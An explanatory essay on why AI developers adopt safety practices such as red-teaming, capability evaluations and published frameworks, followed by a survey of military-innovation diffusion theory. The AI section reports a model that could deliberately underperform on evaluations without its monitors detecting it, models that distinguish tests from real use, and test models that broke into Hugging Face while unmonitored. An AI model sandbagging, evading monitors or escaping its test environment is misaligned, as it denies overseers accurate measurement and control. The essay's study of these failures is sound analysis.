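# Why some organizations adopt AI safety practices and others do not

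## What are AI safety practices, and what counts as adopting one?

Companies that build similar AI models treat safety very differently. Some attack their own models before release, test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and let outsiders check the results, while others do little of this or publish nothing to show that they do it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the same set of safety promises, and the scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

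A safety practice is a routine that an AI developer follows to find or reduce the harm its models could do. A test that staff run on every new model, with somebody obliged to act on the result, counts as a practice, but a researcher's one-off experiment does not. Social scientists have long studied why some organizations adopt a new routine while others in the same position do not, and much of this work concerns armies and navies.

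### The main practices

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a model to find its failures before others do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its own staff and outside testers looked for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company also ran automated attackers against the model and retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). On one set of jailbreaks that asked for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

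Red-teamers mostly look for holes in a model's safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model could do without those safeguards, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such evaluation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them to run commands on the host machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

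A high score on such a test is better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than a low score is that it lacks one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

Staged deployment means releasing a model to successively larger groups, with the option to stop or change course between stages. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to give its advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to more people who defend computer systems, through an access program called Daybreak Blue.

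A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Most frameworks use if-then rules. For example, if a model can significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain protections in place before continuing. Anthropic revises its policy often. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 all took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026.

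System cards are reports that developers publish alongside a new model, with the results of their safety tests. The results can be unfavorable. For example, OpenAI's summary for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected.

In third-party assessment, people outside the company examine its models or how it handles them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that it can show the material to outsiders who then publish their conclusions. In the first assessment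 under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal and did so, but they still have to take much of the assessment's basis on trust.

Developers are still inventing safety practices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any large training run of a certain type. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants write similar arguments. OpenAI called its proposal an aspiration.

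### The pledges

Experts agreed on most of these practices before most companies had promised them. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading developers should do, and 51 answered (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of the respondents, 98% agreed that developers should red-team their models, evaluate them for dangerous capabilities and submit to third-party audits. Across the 50 proposed practices, respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly on average than academics did. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the survey is weak evidence of what chief executives or product managers thought. Still, ignorance of what experts recommended is a poor explanation for why companies later differed in adopting these practices.

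The first big public promise came in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for risks including weapons and hacking. Others covered sharing information about dangers, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), paying outsiders who find flaws, and reporting publicly on what models can do. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching AI features of its own.

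Wang and colleagues point out that the July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a signatory's next model if that model was weaker than the best existing one. The September text instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. Neither round included a way to check whether companies kept their commitments.

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies made a more specific promise to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR had introduced the idea in 2023. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies that had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. At least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories therefore had not published one.

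The twelve documents differ on the commitments that would cost companies the most to keep. All of them include some measures to protect a model in use. Nine set conditions under which the company would halt a release, and eight set conditions under which it would halt development. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) do both, and Cohere's does neither. California law now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but nobody was required to when these companies began doing so.

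The newest pledge is vaguer than the Seoul one. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators.

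### Inventing, announcing, carrying out, keeping

Saying that a company "has" a safety practice can mean at least four things: the company thought of the practice, announced it, carries it out, or has kept it up after it became burdensome. Signed pledges are easy to count, so they can be mistaken for adoption.

An organization can promote a safety practice without carrying it out. METR, for example, introduced the idea of the safety framework but has no frontier models of its own to apply one to. A company may also red-team every model and tell nobody, in which case a researcher who relies on public documents will miss it. The American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) made the study of how new ideas spread into a field with a common vocabulary, made similar distinctions. In later editions of the book, a person or organization first learns of an innovation,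 then forms a view of it, decides whether to adopt it, implements the decision, and finally confirms it or gives the innovation up. A public announcement is evidence of the decision but not of the later stages. For safety purposes, adoption means both deciding to use a practice and implementing it.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models is a good case because the company succeeded and failed at different points with the same practice. Monitoring means running software that checks a model's actions, and sometimes its internal activity or written reasoning, and raises an alarm or stops the model when it does something unauthorized. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had such safeguards on its public products. It had also announced a rule in its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, that a model with Critical capabilities needs safeguards during development, whether or not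 the company plans to release it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At least one of the models was unreleased, and monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

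So OpenAI had announced a rule about the safeguard and was applying the safeguard for its customers, yet had left it off a model in its own laboratory. The weak point was the company's estimate of the model's ability. Every framework built on capability thresholds has this weakness, because a developer that guesses too low never triggers its own rule. The 2023 White House promises would not have addressed the problem either, because the ones on product safety were about making products safe before public release, and this model had not been released.

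OpenAI's next steps bear on whether it will keep the practice when doing so is a burden. It paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until August 28. It also required a new form of monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and the company slowed that model's development, as required under its framework.

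That took money and caused a delay, and a company interested only in appearances would probably have found a cheaper response. But the delay was short. Astra was on the market by September 3. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted its systems. The rewrite could tighten the company's rules or let it avoid them, and it will take several more expensive releases to tell which.

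### Diffusion, and why a dozen developers make a poor curve

Adoption happens inside one organization, while diffusion is the spread of a practice across many organizations over time. Rogers's best-known claim about diffusion is that the share of adopters tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

Early research on hybrid seed corn did much to set the pattern for the field. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, in a study published in 1943, found that Iowa farmers took more than ten years to adopt the new seed, and that most of them planted only a fraction of their fields with it in the first years. The simplest explanation for the S treats adoption like an infection. Suppose that K organizations will adopt in the end and that N have done so already. If holdouts learn from adopters, the number of new adopters per year is roughly

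r × N × (K − N) / K

where r stands for how persuasive each contact is. When N is small there is hardly anyone to learn from, and when N is close to K there is hardly anyone left to persuade. The pace is fastest halfway.

Rogers also grouped adopters by when they adopted. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, the next 34% are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards. Applied to AI developers, "laggard" is best read as meaning only that a company takes up a practice much later than its peers, or never.

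It is hard to borrow much more than the vocabulary. Among twelve developers, 2.5% is less than a third of one company. The counts of published frameworks are also too small to show what curve adoption is following or where it will level off. There was one framework in September 2023, the first edition of *Common Elements* covered three in August 2024, and there were twelve in December 2025. An S-curve fits those counts exactly and implies that about 39 developers will eventually publish a framework. Had the August 2024 count been four instead of three, the same calculation would give about 15. Steady doubling every seven or eight months, without levelling off, fits the original counts nearly as well.

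More exact dates would not fix this, because the companies did not decide independently. Seven of them made their White House commitments together in July 2023 because the government had asked them to. The timing of such a jump in adoption reflects when the government made its request, which the infection model does not account for.

It is also unclear which organizations to include when calculating an adoption rate. Of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, eight (50%) had published a framework by the end of 2025. The share was at most 60% among the Seoul signatories, and surely far lower among all the organizations in the world that train large models. Frameworks, unlike hybrid corn, also change as they spread, and one with no condition for halting a release counts the same as one that has such a condition. With so few developers, researchers can learn more by comparing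 what particular companies had to spend and change to adopt a given practice.

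## How does adoption-capacity theory explain who takes up a military innovation?

Adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on what armed forces need in order to adopt it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out the theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that an adopter needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organization able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Rich states can usually find the money but often struggle with the organizational change, which smaller and nimbler rivals may find easier.

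The theory explains states' ability to adopt an innovation more than their desire to. Horowitz also considered a state's interests, strategic situation, domestic politics and knowledge of the innovation to predict what it would do, but he did not try to explain why states want to adopt.

### What spreads, and how states can respond

A major military innovation, in Horowitz's sense, is a large change in how leading armed forces fight, intended to turn their resources into power more efficiently. A new weapon alone does not qualify. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz notes that every country in Europe got railroads, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project force rapidly. Rivals that already had the same equipment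 then had to copy the Prussian army's organization.

An innovation begins to spread at its "demonstration point", when a first mover's action gives other states a reasonable idea of what the innovation can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then try to adopt the innovation, try to counter it, ally with the first mover, ally against it, or stay neutral. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons allied with the United States instead and accepted the obligations of an alliance, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A state may therefore lack an innovation because it is unable to adopt it or because it prefers another response.

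Horowitz called the first demand financial intensity, meaning the resources a state has to mobilize to adopt an innovation. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology also has civilian uses. Railroads, unlike stealth aircraft, had a civilian market. Merchants wanted them for shipping goods, so dense networks spread around the world and no army could keep the advantage to itself for long.

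The second demand is for organizational capital. In business research, the term means a company's stock-market value minus the value of its physical assets. Horowitz described the military version as a "virtual stockpile of change assets", which shows in an armed force's doctrine, education and training.

He stated the theory in words, but its core fits in two inequalities. If an innovation requires an amount F of money and K of organizational capital, and an actor has f and k, the actor can adopt successfully only when

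f ≥ F and k ≥ K.

Both conditions have to hold, and at least in the short run, extra money does not make up for a shortage of organizational capital. A higher F or K should slow an innovation's spread across all states and make any given state less likely to attempt it.

### Three signs of organizational capital

Nobody can observe k directly, so Horowitz looked for it in three places.

He first looked at experimentation, because an armed force that already spends heavily on trying out disruptive ideas should find it easier to adopt another. For states, he measured this with budget data.

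Horowitz also looked at critical task focus, or how an organization understands its own job, which he assessed by reading internal documents. He took the idea from the political scientist James Q. Wilson's work on bureaucracy. During the Vietnam War, the U.S. Army saw its task as applying overwhelming firepower, confusing a method with its goal. It sent units on search-and-destroy missions, measured progress by counting bodies, and found it hard to learn counterinsurgency. The U.S. Marine Corps defines its objectives more broadly, which should make change easier. In this theory, a narrower focus means less organizational capital.

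Finally, Horowitz looked at organizational age. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that stable societies accumulate groups with an interest in blocking change, and Horowitz applied the idea to armed forces. As an organization ages, it adds layers of command, and more people can veto a decision. Some of them owe their rank to skills that a new method would make less valuable. Older organizations therefore have less organizational capital. For states, Horowitz measured age from the last regime change or the last defeat in a major war, because either can give a military the chance to rebuild. He measured a militant group's age from its founding, since defeat usually destroys the group.

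The reasoning about age is the easiest to dispute. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* objects that an old organization may have survived because it was good at adapting. It also criticizes the three indicators for omitting factors that plausibly matter, such as the workforce's education.

Horowitz does not include size in his list. He drew on studies of business, including Clayton Christensen's work on disk drive makers, which found that large firms were good at improving their existing products but often failed when an innovation required them to work differently. Their experience made them worse at seeing the new method's promise and gave many of their staff a reason to resist it.

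### Four combinations

MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg presents the theory's predictions as a grid in the lecture slides for *Emerging Technology + International Security*. The table below rearranges them.

| Money required | Organizational change required | Spread | Expected shift of power | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and short-lived | Chemical warfare |
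| High | Low | Medium | Tends to strengthen existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| High | High | Slow | Large and long-lasting | Carrier warfare |

An expensive innovation and one that requires deep reorganization may spread at the same medium pace, but different actors adopt them. A high price keeps out actors that lack money, while the need to reorganize can keep out successful ones, because they have the most invested in the old way of doing things. The need to reorganize should also give the first mover a longer lead, because rivals cannot catch up just by spending more.

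Being first has a drawback, because later adopters face lower barriers and have less obsolete equipment. Britain's launch of the *Dreadnought*, the first battleship armed throughout with big guns, made older battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Germany had less to replace, and although it was behind at first, it then gained on Britain.

The demands of an innovation can also change over time. Horowitz argued that nuclear weapons have become less of a financial burden as information has spread and more scientists have gained experience with them. A state can also pay for a nuclear program gradually, and even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. This is his best answer to the case of North Korea, which the Yale reviewer describes as a very poor country that got the bomb because it badly wanted one. The answer is reasonable, but it shows how flexible the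 theory can be. A defender can say that cost kept most poor states out, then explain any exception by saying that the cost must have fallen or that the state must have spread it over time. To rule out that kind of reasoning, someone would have to estimate the cost before knowing which states got the bomb.

The book's four main cases are carriers, nuclear weapons, suicide bombing and the battleship. The battleship made medium financial and organizational demands, and none of the four was both cheap and organizationally easy. With roughly one case for each combination, it is also hard to separate the effects of money and organization from whatever else is peculiar to, say, nuclear weapons.

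### Carrier warfare: expensive and hard to organize

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a source of planes to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield whose planes could strike on their own. Horowitz counts this practice, rather than the ship, as the innovation.

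An aircraft carrier alone is too expensive for most countries, and there is no civilian market to bring its price down. The organizational demands are harder to see from outside. A crew has to run the ship while launching and recovering aircraft, and coordinate all of this with other vessels. In a navy run by battleship admirals, officers also had to accept that the ships they had built their careers on might no longer decide battles.

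The Soviet Union later tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China's navy, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it. Most countries have not tried. Many have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, which are much cheaper than a carrier fleet. Others have sided with the United States or dropped out of the competition for naval power.

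This is the pattern the theory predicts for a practice that demands much of both kinds. Britain is the most useful case because it had the money, the technology and a head start, so a lack of these cannot explain why it fell behind in using carriers. Its commitment to the battleship is a more plausible explanation, and historians can document that commitment without looking at what happened to the carrier.

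The age indicator fits these cases much less well. In 1918 the United States had neither changed its regime nor lost a major war since the eighteenth century, so by Horowitz's rule its navy should have been rigid. The Soviet regime dated only from 1917, yet the Soviet Union failed and the United States did not. If the theory explains these two outcomes, it must do so through critical task focus and experimentation.

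The case also depends on what counts as successful adoption. The Yale reviewer reads Horowitz as treating almost anything less than a supercarrier and its escorts as a failure to adopt. That would exclude France's *Charles de Gaulle*, which launches planes by catapult but is smaller than the American ships. The reviewer suggests measuring adoption by degree, with France close to the top. Carrier warfare would still have spread slowly on that scale, but the gap between the United States and everybody else would look less like the difference between having the capacity and lacking it.

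### Suicide bombing: cheap and hard to organize

Suicide bombing is a sharper test of the theory because it costs so little. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz cites an estimate of about $150 for the materials in one attack. Nearly every militant group could afford that, yet most never adopted the tactic, which suggests that cost was not the main barrier.

Horowitz attributed the difficulty to the organization. Militant groups had traditionally trained members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation, which does not help someone who is meant to die. Recruiters had to find people willing to kill themselves rather than just take risks, and the group had to keep them committed. When members died, the group also lost what they knew. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, at first used trained operatives but later switched to outsiders recruited for a single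 attack, partly to avoid this loss.

Horowitz used Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group, as his benchmark for what adoption required. Hezbollah took shape in 1982 and carried out its first suicide attack that November, before it had settled habits of fighting. Its bombing of the U.S. Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 made the tactic known around the world. Older groups that had been leaders in the 1970s adopted it late or not at all. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) notes that of the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, only the PLO's Fatah faction ever adopted suicide bombing, almost two decades after the tactic appeared.

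The Provisional IRA is Horowitz's most persuasive example. The group's documents list "volunteer safety" (the safety of its members) as one of its criteria for judging an operation. A suicide attack would always fail that test. The group had also modeled itself on a regular army, with brigades, battalions and a general headquarters. It did research and training, and it was very good at improving the methods it already had. It sometimes forced drivers to deliver car bombs by threatening their families, but Horowitz did not count this as adoption because the drivers were not members.

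Al Qaeda was flexible in the mid-1990s because it had mostly financed and trained others until then and had few settled habits of its own. It also had money, weapons and committed members. Osama bin Laden still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite deep religious differences between the groups, and they used what they learned in the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Horowitz reads the episode as evidence that adopting the tactic took tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down.

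### The study of 233 groups

To find out whether these cases were typical, Horowitz used a database of 823 militant groups covering 1968 to mid-2006. He dropped groups that had attacked only once or had never killed anybody, because some of them may not have been real organizations. Of the remaining 233 groups, 41 had used suicide attacks. Including the 192 that had not was an improvement on the work of the political scientist Robert Pape, who had argued that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing but had looked only at groups that used it. Occupation would explain little about which groups adopt suicide bombing if non-adopters faced it too.

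Horowitz could not measure experimentation or critical task focus across so many secretive groups, so the statistics test only age. He defined a group's age as 2006 minus the year it formed, and used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that a group adopted suicide bombing and A is its age, his simplest model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.407 − 0.066 × A.

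Each additional ten years of age roughly halves a group's odds of adoption. A group formed in 2001 has a predicted probability of adopting of about 32%, compared with about 5% for one formed in 1969, like the Provisional IRA.

Other factors could produce the same pattern, so Horowitz controlled for the groups' motivations, whether they came from Lebanon, Israel or post-invasion Iraq, and whether they had strong ties to Al Qaeda. The effect of age shrank by about a quarter but remained statistically significant. Nationalist groups were no more likely than others to adopt, which counts against Pape's explanation. With the other factors held constant, the odds of adoption were between six and seven times as high for religious groups, and also for groups with ties to Al Qaeda.

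A further model let the effect of age differ between religious and other groups. Among religious groups, the predicted probability of adoption was between 50% and 60% for groups up to five years old, but fell to 27% at age fifteen and 15% at age twenty-two. Among other groups it was never much above 8%, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz suggested that religious networks gave groups access to the necessary know-how, so whether they could use it depended on their own flexibility. Groups outside those networks often lacked the know-how, however flexible they were.

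That is plausible, but 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic, and no religious group of another faith adopted the tactic. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of religious networks in general from the particular history of Islamist groups after Hezbollah. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka are also a prominent exception. They were not a religious group, yet they carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, nearly as many as all the groups in the Middle East combined. Horowitz pointed out that the Tigers were a young group when the tactic appeared and that some members had trained with groups in the Middle East and North Africa.

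A group may also decide to adopt first and then look for a teacher, in which case its tie to an adopter is a result of the decision. Horowitz replied that such a group would not search unless it had something to learn. He is right, but if many groups chose their teachers this way, his estimate of the tie's effect is too high.

### Did Horowitz measure capacity, or infer it from success?

A theory of capacity becomes circular if the only evidence that an organization could adopt something is that it did. To avoid this, Horowitz wrote that capacity has to be measured separately from adoption, using information from just before the innovation appeared. The Yale reviewer thinks he did not fully solve the problem, because he defines organizational capital so loosely that readers may credit a state with the capacity whenever they see it succeed.

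The charge fits some parts of the theory better than others. A group's founding date is fixed before it adopts anything, so nobody can revise it to fit the outcome. The Provisional IRA's criteria for a good operation come from its own documents, so they are independent evidence too. But Horowitz had no such evidence for two of his other examples. He suggested that Fatah's skill at hijackings and assaults may have narrowed its idea of its task, and that the Tamil Tigers' violent beginnings may have given them an unusually broad one. If Fatah had adopted early and the Tigers had refused, both histories could easily have been interpreted the opposite way.

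The benchmark is also a weak point. Horowitz inferred how much organizational capital an innovation requires from how much the first mover had, so he had to decide who the first mover was. He acknowledged that Hezbollah was not technically the first group to use suicide bombing, but chose it because it ran the first real campaign and became famous for it. Carriers raise the same problem, because the navy that built the first one was not among those that first used them well. If the first mover is whoever first succeeded, the measure of what success requires depends partly on who succeeded. A single benchmark also cannot show which of its features mattered. Hezbollah was young, but it was also religious, had Iranian help and was fighting foreign troops.

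The statistical study is not strictly circular, but its measure of age has a different flaw. Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed Horowitz's data in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case of suicide bombing does not support the theory. They restated their reasons in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity* (2015). Horowitz measured every group's age from its formation to 2006, even if the group had ended before then. A group that lasted one year therefore has an age of 23 if it formed in 1983 but an age of 1 if it formed in 2005, although neither group had time to become bureaucratic.

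The problem affects even Hezbollah, which adopted suicide bombing in its first year. Horowitz argues that it could do so because it was young, yet his simplest model gives it an age of 24 and only about a 12% probability of adoption. The age variable actually records when a group formed. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when suicide bombing was already famous and some militants may have started groups intending to use it.

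Horowitz answered that he was interested in comparing groups that formed before suicide attacks appeared with groups that formed after. He also ran new tests, including one that accounted for the last year each group was active. Gilli and Gilli were not satisfied, because a group active from 1987 to 1997 saw many more suicide attacks it could imitate than one active from 1977 to 1987. Later groups may have adopted the tactic more often because they had more examples, regardless of their internal flexibility.

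Horowitz's strongest evidence that young groups were more likely to adopt is a list of each adopter's age in the year it adopted. Many were very young, including in the 1980s and 1990s. But the list leaves out non-adopters, so it cannot show that young groups adopted at a higher rate than old ones. Horowitz had found the same gap in Pape's work. A better test would follow every group year by year and check whether younger groups were more likely than older ones to start using the tactic in a given year. Groups compared within the same year would have had the same chance to hear about it.

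Gilli and Gilli tested organizational size instead, because the business research behind the theory often attributes rigidity to size. They sorted groups into four classes, from under 100 members to over 10,000. If large organizations are rigid, large groups should have adopted less often, but size made no difference in some models and larger groups were more likely to adopt in others. Horowitz objected that size is not part of his theory and that the classes were too broad. The first objection is somewhat at odds with a footnote in his own earlier article, where he suggested that larger groups might be less likely to adopt and regretted the lack of data to check.

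Gilli and Gilli's most important criticism is that Horowitz's model may count a lack of interest as a lack of ability. Horowitz assumed that all militant groups had reason to consider an effective new tactic because they live under constant threat of extinction, but some groups may never have wanted it. Gilli and Gilli argued that suicide bombing appeals most to groups whose enemies are hard to attack by other means. As a rough measure of this difficulty, they used the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups facing more heavily armored enemies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. When they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

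Horowitz pointed out that armored vehicles are a crude measure of how hard it is to attack a police station or a parliament. They do not measure how hard it is to attack a bus, and Hamas attacked buses repeatedly. The vehicle data also stop in 2001, before most of the study's adopters had begun using the tactic. The reanalysis shows that the support for the theory in these data is fragile, but these limits mean it does not prove that motive matters more than capacity. Gilli and Gilli did not reject the wider idea, and in separate work on drones they found that organizational difficulties slow adoption.

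The clearest evidence that an actor lacked the capacity to adopt an innovation would be that it tried and failed. The Soviet Union's decades of work on aircraft carriers fit that description. Among militant groups, Horowitz names the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army that reportedly tried and failed to adopt suicide bombing. For most of the other non-adopters in his study, nobody has shown whether they tried.

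## What else makes armed forces change or refuse to change?

Some armed forces with plenty of money and talent have ignored a promising idea for decades, while others have rushed to adopt a bad one. Explanations that compete with Horowitz's are based on civilian leaders, officers' careers, the prestige of foreign armies and the expertise of arms makers.

### Pressure from civilians

The political scientist Barry Posen observed that armed forces are bureaucracies and dislike uncertainty. A doctrine, or agreed way of fighting, settles what to buy and how to train. It also gives a service some protection from interference by politicians, which Posen counts among the sources of uncertainty, according to the Niskanen Center. A service left alone therefore tends to keep its existing doctrine.

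In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that civilian leaders look more closely at their armed forces when a threat grows or after a defeat, and then make them change. Since politicians rarely know much about tactics, they need allies inside the service, whom Posen called "mavericks".

British air defense is the classic case. For most of the 1920s and 1930s, the Royal Air Force (RAF) believed that the only defense against bombers was a bomber force of its own. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* describes how fear of French bombers led Britain to set up an air defense command in 1925, and how interest faded after the two countries signed the Treaty of Locarno later that year. Interest returned only when Hitler began to build an air force. In 1937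 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, concluded that the RAF should prepare for a long war instead of a knockout blow. He wanted it to give priority to fighters, which were cheaper and faster to build than bombers. Many officers objected, but in 1938 the government cut bomber production and raised production of the fighters that won the Battle of Britain two years later.

Inskip also had a maverick in Hugh Dowding, who had run the RAF's research and development, which many officers considered a dead end. In 1936 the RAF passed him over for its top post and gave him the new Fighter Command, which it considered secondary to Bomber Command.

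The timing fits Posen's theory less well. Fighter Command already existed when Inskip made his decision, and a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard had been experimenting with radar since the mid-1930s. Inskip's decision helps explain why Dowding had enough planes, but not why he had a radar network to direct them. The German threat didn't clearly call for fighters either, since Britain had spent years responding to foreign bombers by building more bombers. Threat and civilian pressure explain more about why a service is pushed to act than about what it ends up doing.

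### Who gets promoted

Stephen Rosen, another political scientist, thought his colleagues had exaggerated what civilians can do. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he described innovation as a struggle among officers of the same service. It begins when respected senior officers form what he called "a new theory of victory", an idea of how their side will win the next war. They work out what tasks the theory requires, then make sure younger officers who perform those tasks can rise to high rank. Otherwise, an officer who learns the new method ends up in a specialty that never leads to admiral, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War* (2014).

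The U.S. Navy's aviators had such a route. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, headed the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933. When others wanted to move the navy's pilots into a separate air force, he fought to keep them in the regular navy, where they could compete for senior commands. From 1926 the law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers with aviation qualifications, which gave ambitious officers a reason to qualify. Ernest King, who later led the navy through the Second World War, qualified as a pilot in 1927 at the age of 48.

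This fills a gap in the adoption-capacity account of carriers. The U.S. Navy may have been more open to change because it had less invested in battleships than Britain, but somebody still had to give aviators power over the fleet. Yet Congress enacted the 1926 rule, so even Rosen's best case needed help from civilians. British air defense fits Rosen's argument less well, because Dowding succeeded after a career in an unpromising specialty and without ever getting the top job. A new promotion path can also result from innovation, since a service may start promoting specialists only after it has accepted that their method works.

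Rosen's mechanism is slow because junior officers take decades to reach the top. He concluded that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime and that wars bring mostly smaller adaptations. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) questions whether this is still true.

### Copying the armies that others admire

Armed forces also copy one another, and the usual explanation is competition. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, expected states to imitate the most capable power because falling behind is dangerous. If he was right, armed forces should copy what works.

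Theo Farrell, a scholar of war, argued that armed forces also copy what a proper army is supposed to look like. Officers from different countries read the same manuals and attend each other's staff colleges, and they come to share an idea of professionalism. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, lists three sources of change that Farrell identified with Terry Terriff: emulation of other professional militaries, external shocks, and senior leaders who reshape a force's culture.

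Farrell's best-known example is Ireland. Irish republicans fought Britain as guerrillas from 1919 to 1921. After independence, the new state built a small conventional army modeled on Britain's, although it could not afford to equip one properly and had little hope of beating Britain in a conventional battle. Preparing for another guerrilla campaign would have been cheaper, and the founders knew how to fight one. If the army's purpose was to deter or resist a British invasion, the choice is hard to explain on military grounds.

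Copying can make sense even when it doesn't help a military fight better. Griffin cites a study by Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Laugen Haaland of how Norway developed its joint doctrine, the common rules under which its army, navy and air force fight together. The study shows that small states sometimes innovate for reasons unrelated to combat, and that the result can still serve their wider strategy.

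*The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas* (2003), a collection edited by Emily Goldman and Leslie Eliason, stresses that local culture and institutions affect which practices a force borrows and how it changes them, so exact copies are rare.

It is hard to prove that prestige was the motive, because the most admired army is often the one that has just won a war, and a general who copies it may want either respect or victory. Cases like Ireland are valuable because the admired model was different from the useful one. Horowitz had a different objection, which Lin-Greenberg summarizes as "compatible, but incomplete". Shared norms can explain why forces grow more alike, but not why some adopt an innovation while others that admire it just as much do not.

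### Know-how that money cannot buy quickly

Goldman wrote that military hardware "is often easy to acquire", and Horowitz also thought that copying a specific technology was not very difficult. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this was true a century ago but no longer is for the most advanced weapons.

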